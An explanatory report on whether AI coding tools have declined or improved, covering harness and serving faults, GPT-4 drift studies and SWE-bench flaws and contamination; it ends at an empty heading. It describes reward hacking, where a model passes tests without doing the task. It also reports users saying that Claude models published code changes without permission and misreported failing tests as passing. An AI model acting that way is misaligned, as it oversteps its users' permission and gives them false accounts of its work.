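# Whether AI coding tools are improving or declining, and how web search affects their accuracy

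## What a coding tool consists of and what counts as better or worse

An AI coding tool is software that writes, changes and explains computer programs in response to instructions in ordinary language. Early tools completed the line a programmer was typing. Current ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work as agents, which means they take a task, open and edit files, run the program's tests and continue until the job looks finished. Each depends on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next.

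Users disagree about whether AI coding tools are getting better. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some heavy users of Claude Code were cancelling their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". An article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum claimed that newer coding assistants in general were getting worse. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that early testers of Astra, released in November 2026, described loops that led nowhere, abandoned assignments and confusing summaries. One project reportedly ran worse after days of attempted improvements. Testers also praised Astra for spotting problems that other models had missed.

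Most measurements, however, show improvement. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a test in which the company asked two models to cut loading times across every page of a web application. Opus 5.5 succeeded 39 times out of 40, while Opus 5 made smaller gains and changed how the application behaved.

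Those figures come from vendors, who choose which ones to publish, but some demanding users report much the same. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that he had to correct Claude Code too often to use it daily until Claude Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025, and that the default result was generally right after that. Much of the disagreement comes from people comparing different things, so it isn't simply a conflict between users' experience and benchmark results. Knowing what happens when someone uses a coding tool helps show what those things are.

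### What happens to one request

When a programmer types "fix this bug", the request goes first to the **harness**, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and files. Claude Code is a harness for Claude. The harness combines the request with the earlier conversation, some of the project's files, a list of available tools and a **system prompt**, the vendor's standing instructions on matters such as reply length. It then sends all of this to the vendor's servers, along with the name of a model.

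The harness also sends a setting for **reasoning effort**, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better output, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, but it takes longer and uses up people's usage allowance faster. The vendor picks a default that balances these effects. Claude Code users can change the setting with a command, but Anthropic found that most kept the default.

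The **serving system**, at the other end, is the computers and software that run the model. The same model can run on several kinds of hardware. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that in 2025 the company ran Claude on three families of chips and offered it through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. According to a company video that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic has since added AMD's chips, and each family needs its own software. Anthropic says it aims for the same quality on every platform, but a mistake in the software for one kind of chip can make answers worse for some users without affecting others.

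The **model weights** are the numbers set by training, and there may be hundreds of billions of them. The model uses the weights and the text it has been given to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The serving software then draws a token at random based on these probabilities. In a common method called top-p sampling, it keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, then draws from those. The process repeats for each new token.

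Because of that random draw, the same request can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday with no change to any part of the tool, so one bad afternoon is weak evidence about its quality.

A model cannot open a file by itself. It writes a request to use a **tool**, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model sees on its next turn. For the bug, the model might read the error message, find the function, edit it, run the tests, read the new failure and edit again. Web search is another such tool. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an organisation's administrator can switch it off, so a user may lack it even when the model supports it. Two people at different firms can therefore both use Opus 5.5 but have different tools.

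A vendor can change nearly every part of a coding tool at any time without changing the model's name, including the harness, the system prompt, the default effort, the search tool and the serving system. Anthropic traced one wave of complaints in 2025 to its serving system and another in spring 2026 to changes in and around its harness.

The weights are more stable, since they change only when someone changes them, but a company can also put new weights behind an old name. Developers can guard against this by using a **snapshot**, a fixed, dated version of a model that they can call again later. For example, the name claude-opus-4-1-20250805 includes the date 5 August 2025. A snapshot fixes only the weights, so everything around them can still change.

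### How a model learns to code, and when its knowledge stops

Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text, including public code, manuals and programmers' discussions, adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token. Predicting the next line of a program well requires weights that capture a good deal about how programs work. But a model trained only in this way imitates what people write, including their bugs. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller body of material, such as good example answers and people's ratings.

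Next, developers train the model with rewards. They give it a programming task that comes with automatic tests and let it make several attempts. Suppose it makes ten and three pass. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.3. In one common method, the training program subtracts that average from each reward, so a pass scores +0.7 and a failure −0.3. It then adjusts the weights to make the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing ones less likely. Over a great many tasks, this favours useful habits, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. Training can run on this scale because no person has to grade the work.

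The technical name is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In *2025*, his review of that year, Willison (2025) dates its rise to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024. In a talk at PyCon US in May 2026, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 on reinforcement learning, and he connected that work with the arrival of coding agents good enough for real use.

The model is rewarded for code that passes the tests, even if the code is wrong. It can therefore learn to pass the tests without doing the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs. Researchers call this reward hacking. It gives some reason to worry that test scores could rise faster than the quality of the code.

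All this training uses material gathered up to some date, the **knowledge cutoff**. Vendors may give two dates for one model. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on public information up to July 2025, but that its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event or software release for months afterwards, so the training data contains less about the last few months before the cutoff.

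The cutoff also falls well before the release date. Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026 with training data up to August 2025, according to Anthropic's help pages, which warn that a model may not have accurate information about anything later. If a library (a package of ready-made code) renamed a function in October 2025, Opus 4.6 would probably write the old name unless the harness or a search supplied the new documentation. An unchanged snapshot can therefore become less useful over time as libraries change.

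### Four comparisons

"Better" and "worse" need a second thing to compare with, and in arguments about coding tools people slide between four of them.

People usually compare one model generation with the next by using a **benchmark**, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. A generation is a newly trained model released under a new name or number, as when Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5. In a typical coding benchmark, each task consists of a real project with a known fault, a description of the fault, and tests that a correct repair must pass. The score is the percentage of faults the model repairs. A benchmark can also be very small. Willison, for example, asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle.

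A benchmark score measures the whole set-up, including the harness and the effort setting, so a fair test of two models keeps those the same. Usefulness also doesn't rise in proportion to the score. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) regards Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as incremental improvements that nevertheless turned coding agents from tools that often made mistakes into ones reliable enough for daily use. A small improvement in each step can have a large effect on a whole job. If a job takes 20 steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 36% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 82% of the time.

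Testing one model name over time can reveal **drift**, a change in the behaviour of a service whose name has stayed the same. The tester sends the same questions to the same name, months apart. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley did this with GPT-4 in 2023, giving it 500 prime numbers to classify. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that it labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, suspected that GPT-4 had never really been checking for primes and that its usual answer had simply changed from yes to no. Because every number in the test was prime, such a change would look like the loss of a skill. The results show that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but they don't establish that it became worse at identifying primes.

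A complaint that Claude Code is worse than last month is about the whole product, because subscribers experience all its parts at once. It can be true even if the model is as good as before. The complaints in the spring of 2026 had real causes, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that these were in the harness, not the models. Causes are hard to separate from the outside. On 16 April 2026, for example, Anthropic introduced both a new model, Opus 4.7, and a revised system prompt in Claude Code, so any comparison of that week with the week before reflected both changes.

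*Users' results over time* include the hours people spend, the faults that reach customers and the changes that a project accepts. These results are what most buyers care about, but they are the hardest to attribute to the tool, because users change too. They learn how to phrase requests, and they attempt harder things. Willison's resolution for 2026 was to be more ambitious and take on as many new projects as he liked. A developer who does that may see as many failures as the year before, even with a much better tool.

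| Comparison | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One model generation against the next | Whether newer models solve more of a given set of tasks | Whether a product works as well today as it did last month |
| One model name over time | Whether the weights or the serving system behind that name have changed the answers | Faults in the harness, or whether the change matters in real work |
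| One product over time | Whether the tool as sold has slipped or improved | Which part is responsible |
| Users' results over time | Whether people get more done, and with fewer faults | How much is due to the tool and how much to skill or harder tasks |

Many of the contradictions go away once the comparisons are separated. Suppose a product solves 40 of 100 tasks in early 2025, 70 in February 2026 and 65 that April. A subscriber who complains in April that the product has got worse since February is right, and so is a researcher who reports a large gain since early 2025.

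The dispute over GPT-6.2 is messier because the testers judged a new generation by working with it, while the benchmark scores came from set tasks, and the two groups may not have had the same model. Keverenge reports that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them. He may well be right, but he has an interest in saying so. Repeating the failed jobs on the released version would be a better test.

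### Models and dates

Because the evidence runs from 2023 to December 2026, it is easy to mistake a finding about an old model for one about the present. These are the main models, in order of release:

- **March 2023:** GPT-4, from OpenAI.
- **September 2024:** o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.
- **February 2025:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, together with the first version of Claude Code.
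- **August 2025:** GPT-5.
- **September 2025:** Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- **November 2025:** GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.
- **February 2026:** Claude Opus 4.6.
- **April 2026:** Claude Opus 4.7.
- **June 2026:** Claude Fable 5, which went on general release on 9 June, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported. US export controls took it away three days later, and it came back on 1 July.
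- **September 2026:** GPT-6 Astra and, on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5.
- **9 November 2026:** Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model, open only to organisations that apply for access.
- **November 2026:** Gemini 4, from Google, in three versions that EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) lists as Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen. Carbon became available on 10 November.
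- **17 November 2026:** GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

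## Has a tool declined while keeping its name?

Users have complained since at least 2023 that AI tools were quietly getting worse under the same name, and several investigations have been published. The best-documented cases are GPT-4 in 2023, where the model changed; Claude in the summer of 2025, where the serving system was at fault; and Claude Code in the spring of 2026, where the harness was at fault. These cases show which symptoms go with which part of a tool, and so where to look first when a tool seems to have declined.

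### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. They sent both snapshots of each model the same questions, kept the default system prompt and set the sampling randomness to almost zero. For most of the tasks they queried the model without a harness, so any large difference had to come from the model or the servers running it.

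The first version of the study, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, tested only primes. For the revised version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. On this larger set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what random guessing would score. The June snapshot labeled nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

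Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton had replied to the first version in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They argued that a model's capability is different from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. Models get their capabilities mainly from the long first stage of training, which is too expensive to repeat. Vendors regularly fine-tune models, which can change how they respond without removing anything they could do before. To check, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the snapshots 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They judged the two GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5 snapshots "equally awful".

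The 84% in the revised study seems to contradict them, because a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%. The results probably differ because the two teams used different composites. About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit is enough to show that they aren't prime. Only about one in twenty has no factor below 30. A model that ruled out numbers by their last digit and called the rest prime would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the 500 composites right, or 84%.

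That is GPT-4's March score, and the examples Chen and colleagues printed also fit the explanation. GPT-4 correctly said that 16450 and 9175 are not prime, but it wrongly said that dividing 4323 by 3 leaves a remainder. The match between the score and the explanation may be partly luck, since GPT-4 also got a few primes wrong. Still, the revised figures are little evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes in March and lost the ability by June.

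The June snapshot had stopped working through the problem. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw this but thought it unimportant, because GPT-4 had only been listing the possible factors without dividing by them.

On another task, the steps clearly mattered. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when they asked for steps, but rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, when they didn't. A different prompt might have brought the steps back. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote in their October slides that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability.

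The coding result supports them most clearly. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems on LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against tests. The share that passed fell from 52% for the March snapshot to 10% for the June one. GPT-4 had become worse at following the instruction to write only code. The June snapshot put triple quotation marks around its programs, which help a web page display code properly but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the study never checked whether the code itself was right. For the revised version, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and tested the programs again. This time 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June ones passed, so GPT-4 had become better at writing the code itself.

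The same kind of problem can make a model seem to have improved. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% in a test where it looked up facts in Wikipedia through a software framework called LangChain. The score rose partly because LangChain had rejected correct answers in March that weren't in the required format.

So Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study didn't show a loss of capability, but the changes in behaviour still caused problems. If a company fed GPT-4's output straight into another program, that program would have broken in June. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, hearing that the right prompt would fix it is little comfort.

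Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 27% of the questions on an opinion survey differently in June than in March. When they ran each snapshot twice, its answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, so chance could not explain most of the change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this kind of repeat run a null test. He argues that anyone who reports no change should also state how large a change the test could have missed. Drift under a fixed name continued after GPT-4. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

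### Claude's serving faults in August and September 2025

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual level of complaints. In its first notice, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic blamed a single update to the serving system for 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1. In September it reported three separate bugs, the earliest of which had started on 5 August.

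That bug sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs, up to a million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the one before, so one programmer could get repeatedly worse answers while a colleague noticed no change, and both could accurately report what they saw.

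On 25 August, a faulty setting on Google's TPU chips introduced another bug, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google did not have this problem.

The bug in token selection was the hardest to find. To pick the next token, the serving software first finds the most probable candidates, a step called top-k. Because each model is spread over many chips, exact sorting was slow, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. In December 2024 its engineers had noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different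 tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on how many requests the chips were handling together, what ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too.

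Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because the faults were rare. Suppose a model normally solves 70% of a benchmark and every misrouted request fails. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score drops to 69.4%, a change too small to distinguish from chance on a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a stray character into a file will probably see the error when it runs the program and correct it, so the task still passes but the user waits longer.

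Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody at first connected them with a routine server change made that day. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

### Claude Code's faults in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026 the serving system was working properly. Anthropic identified changes in Claude Code and two related products, but developers who called the models directly through its **API**, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model, were unaffected.

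On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and on 7 April Anthropic restored the higher setting.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of each recent conversation so that they don't have to reprocess all of it for every message, but they delete the copy after a long pause. The engineers therefore decided that Claude Code would remove the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour,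 to make restarting cheaper.

Instead, the bug removed the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude repeated itself and chose odd tools because it was continuing work without the reasons for what it had already done. The constant deletions also stopped the servers from reusing the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowance unusually fast. The two complaints therefore probably had the same cause. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

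On 16 April Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt to make the wordy new Opus 4.7 more concise. The limit told Claude to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools, and normally no more than 100 in a final reply. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and on one of them both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored about 3% lower with the limit in place. It removed the limit on 20 April.

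Some Anthropic employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. One involved message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. The bug also appeared only after an hour's pause, which a typical automated test doesn't include. Human and automated code reviews missed it too. When Anthropic later gave the faulty change and the related code to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

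### How far to trust a complaint

Both times, users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it, and the company said specific examples from users helped it find the faults. A surge of complaints about a product that seemed fine last month is therefore real evidence that something has changed, but much weaker evidence about what changed.

One user studied stored Claude Code sessions and concluded that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February 2026. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said Claude Code had stopped showing the reasoning by default, so the stored sessions no longer contained all of it, though the model still produced it. He also named two real changes. Opus 4.6 had set the length of its own reasoning since 9 February, and the default effort had fallen in early March. The user was right that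 something had changed but probably mismeasured it. Cherny's answer was incomplete, because it didn't mention the bug that was discarding reasoning.

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported speculation, shared by many users, that Anthropic had weakened Claude to cut costs or to free computing power for its Mythos model. The company denied it. The suspicion was partly right, because Anthropic had deliberately chosen a default that gave up some quality for speed and lower token use. But there is no good evidence that it was saving computing power for Mythos. Maier (2026) points out in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that customers can't check this, because the seller controls settings that affect quality and the buyer can't see them.

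Cherny said that Claude Code had told users about the new default in a dialog box, but one person replying to him hadn't known about it until the output "nosedived", and lost about a day's work. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that people paying for Pro versions of desktop Claude or Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not change the default.

OpenAI has had similar trouble with Codex. In the thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* on OpenAI's forum, some users said the answers had become poor, while others said their editor had frozen or wondered whether the service was down. Only the first of these complaints is about quality.

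In October 2025 OpenAI gave a group of engineers a week to investigate nothing else. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the Codex team that they had found no single large cause, but several small ones:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it.
- When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. Quality fell with each compaction in a session, and more sessions were using it.
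- A bug in token selection sometimes made Codex switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- Users were connecting more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI's tests favoured simpler set-ups.

The team also tested web search and two months of prompt changes and found that neither had made Codex worse. That rules out search as a cause of this decline, but it doesn't show that search makes answers more accurate.

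The investigation still missed a fault, which Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced to a security change that OpenAI had released on 1 October 2025, a month before it published its findings. Codex runs other programs that depend on settings called environment variables. After the change, those programs got different settings from the user's on some computers. As Fitch describes it, the software fell back to something else without an obvious error message. He reported the fault with a way to reproduce it on 8 January 2026, and the fix is dated the next day. A vendor investigation that finds nothing therefore makes a fault less likely but doesn't rule one out.

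The documented cases suggest these links between symptoms and causes:

| What the user sees | Likely part | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code that another program suddenly rejects | The model's formatting | GPT-4, June 2023 |
| Stray foreign characters or sudden changes of language | Token selection in the serving system | Claude, August 2025; Codex, October 2025 |
| Bad answers throughout one conversation while other people have no trouble | Routing to servers | Claude, August 2025 |
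| Shallower work from a particular date that improves at higher effort | Default effort | Claude Code, March 2026 |
| Repetition after a break, and an allowance that runs out quickly | The history that the harness keeps | Claude Code, March 2026 |
| Gradual loss of accuracy in a very long conversation | Compaction | Codex, October 2025 |
| Commands that work in the user's own terminal but not in the agent's | The environment the harness sets up | Codex, October 2025 |

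These are only starting points. A tool that hasn't changed can also produce shallow work because the project has become larger and more tangled.

### An order of checks

It makes sense to begin with the checks that cost least and leave the model until last.

1. Save the request, the output and the date, and look at what failed. A frozen program, code in the wrong format and a wrong answer need different fixes.

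2. Start a new conversation and repeat the request several times. This gets rid of lost reasoning and old summaries, and probably moves the work to another server. If only some attempts fail, the cause may be chance, and detecting a small drop takes far more attempts than most people expect.

3. Find out which model answered and at what effort, then set both by hand. Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, writes that ChatGPT Plus and Go subscribers who used up 160 GPT-5.5 messages in three hours moved to a smaller "mini" model while the screen still showed GPT-5.5. He suspects that this also affected people who signed in to Codex through ChatGPT. That part is one blogger's inference, but it takes only a minute to check.

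4. Switch off added tools and custom instructions, and try the task on a clean copy of the project. If that cures it, the user's own set-up is probably responsible.

5. Look up the tool's version number and release notes, and run the previous version if it is still available. A fault that disappears in the older version is probably in the harness.

6. Send the same request to the same model through the API or another cloud. In the spring of 2026, good results from the API and poor ones from Claude Code would have pointed to the harness. In August 2025, stray characters from Anthropic's own service but not from Amazon's would have pointed to serving. This works best for a single question, because an API request doesn't include Claude Code's instructions and tools.

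7. Run the saved request on a dated snapshot with the original settings. If the snapshot has become worse than its own old answers, the serving system is the main suspect, since the weights are fixed. If it does as well as before and the current name does worse, the vendor may have put new weights behind the name.

Few users will complete all seven, and they don't need to before reporting a problem. A saved example that fails repeatedly is much more useful to the vendor than a general complaint.

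### The complaints of August and September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and nobody has established a cause for the complaints that followed. Within a week, Maier writes, users were saying that it buried its answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug. On the two forums that The Daily Claude (2026) follows, the loudest complaint was about the model's prose. The newsletter reported on 20 August that developers couldn't understand what Opus 5 wrote, and that Anthropic had just added a concise writing style.

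Most of these users were comparing a new model with an older one, so even if they were right, they had not shown that a tool declined while keeping its name. In *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, Mun logadan (2026) accepts that Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but he and the colleagues he asked found it worse to work with because it guessed what they wanted when the older models would have stopped to ask. He suggests that training on self-contained benchmark tasks rewards confident guesses, which is plausible, though he calls the idea baseless speculation.

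A different rumour did concern a tool declining while keeping its name. *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (BriefTea, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic was running an experiment in which "high" effort in recent versions of Claude Code behaved like the old "low". This is thin evidence, because BriefTea is a site of 60-word news summaries. The reported experiment excluded Opus 5, so it couldn't explain the complaints about that model even if the report was true. It also excluded older versions of Claude Code, so a user could have tested the claim by going back to one and repeating a task.

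Complaints continued after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected posts from Hacker News, including one from a programmer who said that Fable 5.1 kept publishing changes to his code without his permission. The site exists to document AI's faults, but the article included praise for Fable and acknowledged that discussions in the week of a launch over-represent annoyed users. It also quoted complaints about out-of-date and wrong answers from Google's Gemini, but these are too vague to show whether anything at Google had changed.

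When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it said the model was much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or go beyond its instructions. This fits what some users had been saying and is the closest thing to confirmation so far, though it comes from Anthropic's own tests. Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, but that speed is little evidence of a problem, because Anthropic had been releasing a new Opus about every two months all year, whether or not people were complaining.

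In the most useful post in The AI Downside's collection, a programmer described exactly what went wrong. After running the tests, Opus searched the results for the word "PASS" and missed four tests that had failed. He thought the problem had started with Opus 4.8. Running the same project several times with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, in the same version of Claude Code and at the same effort level, would show whether he was right.

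## Reading coding benchmark scores across model generations

From August 2024 to early 2026, SWE-bench Verified was the coding benchmark that vendors quoted most when they released a new model. In that time, the top score rose from about a third to about four fifths. OpenAI, which had published the benchmark, then found that many of the tasks its models kept failing were faulty, and that models had seen some of the answers in training. Newer models are better at this kind of work, but the scores are a poor guide to how fast the models have improved.

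### How SWE-bench scores a model

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. Each task starts from a real issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that someone has since dealt with. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's files as they stood just before the fix, then edits the files.

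A grading program runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the human fix, so they check whether the model has fixed the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the human fix, so they check that the model hasn't broken anything else. A model gets credit for a task only if it passes every test in both sets.

Most of the trouble comes from the hidden tests, which programmers wrote to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. After some discussion, the project's programmers decided to warn users that the setting would be removed, and the hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning. The issue doesn't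 mention a warning, so a model could repair the setting correctly and still fail.

OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen SWE-bench for flawed tasks. Each of 1,699 tasks went to three developers, and OpenAI dropped the task if any one of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set had somewhat more easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

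### Scores on SWE-bench Verified

Leading scores then rose quickly. In late 2024 Anthropic reported 49% for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the previous best was 45%. Most of the later figures here come from Anthropic's announcements, collected in Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
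| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% |

Anthropic stopped using its earlier custom harness starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figure for Opus 4.6 is an average of 25 trials with a modified prompt, so its 0.5-point gain over Opus 4.5 is close to meaningless. The early gains are too large for changes like these to explain.

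By February 2026, the best score had risen only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the small gain.

### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they found. They judged that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults:

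- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They demanded a particular way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked. One test for pylint, a program that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a solution that calls the function anything else fails immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for things the task never asked for. One human fix for the mathematics library SymPy had dealt with three issues at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
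- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks OpenAI picked, not the whole benchmark. A strong model kept failing these tasks, and faults are most likely to turn up in such cases. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still more than the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

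These faults mattered less when models were weaker. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks in 2024, so 82 faulty tasks could account for at most a quarter of its failures. Opus 4.5 failed about 95, so the same 82 could account for most of its failures.

OpenAI also found **contamination**, meaning that test tasks or their answers had been in the models' training data. This is hard to avoid because the projects are public and widely discussed. The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

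To look for more, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human fix, and up to 15 turns to coax the same information out of another model. It tested models from three companies:

- GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one task description, produced the exact human fix.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word.
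- Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a third task and its fix, including the new pattern for checking usernames.

In the strongest cases, a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to the answers. The examples show that all three models remembered some tasks, but not how many points each model gained as a result, and OpenAI gave no estimate.

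The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that OpenAI might benefit from calling the benchmark contaminated if rivals did well on it. The suspicion is fair, but OpenAI's own model provided some of the clearest evidence of contamination, and anyone can look up the faulty tests. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### The audit of July 2026

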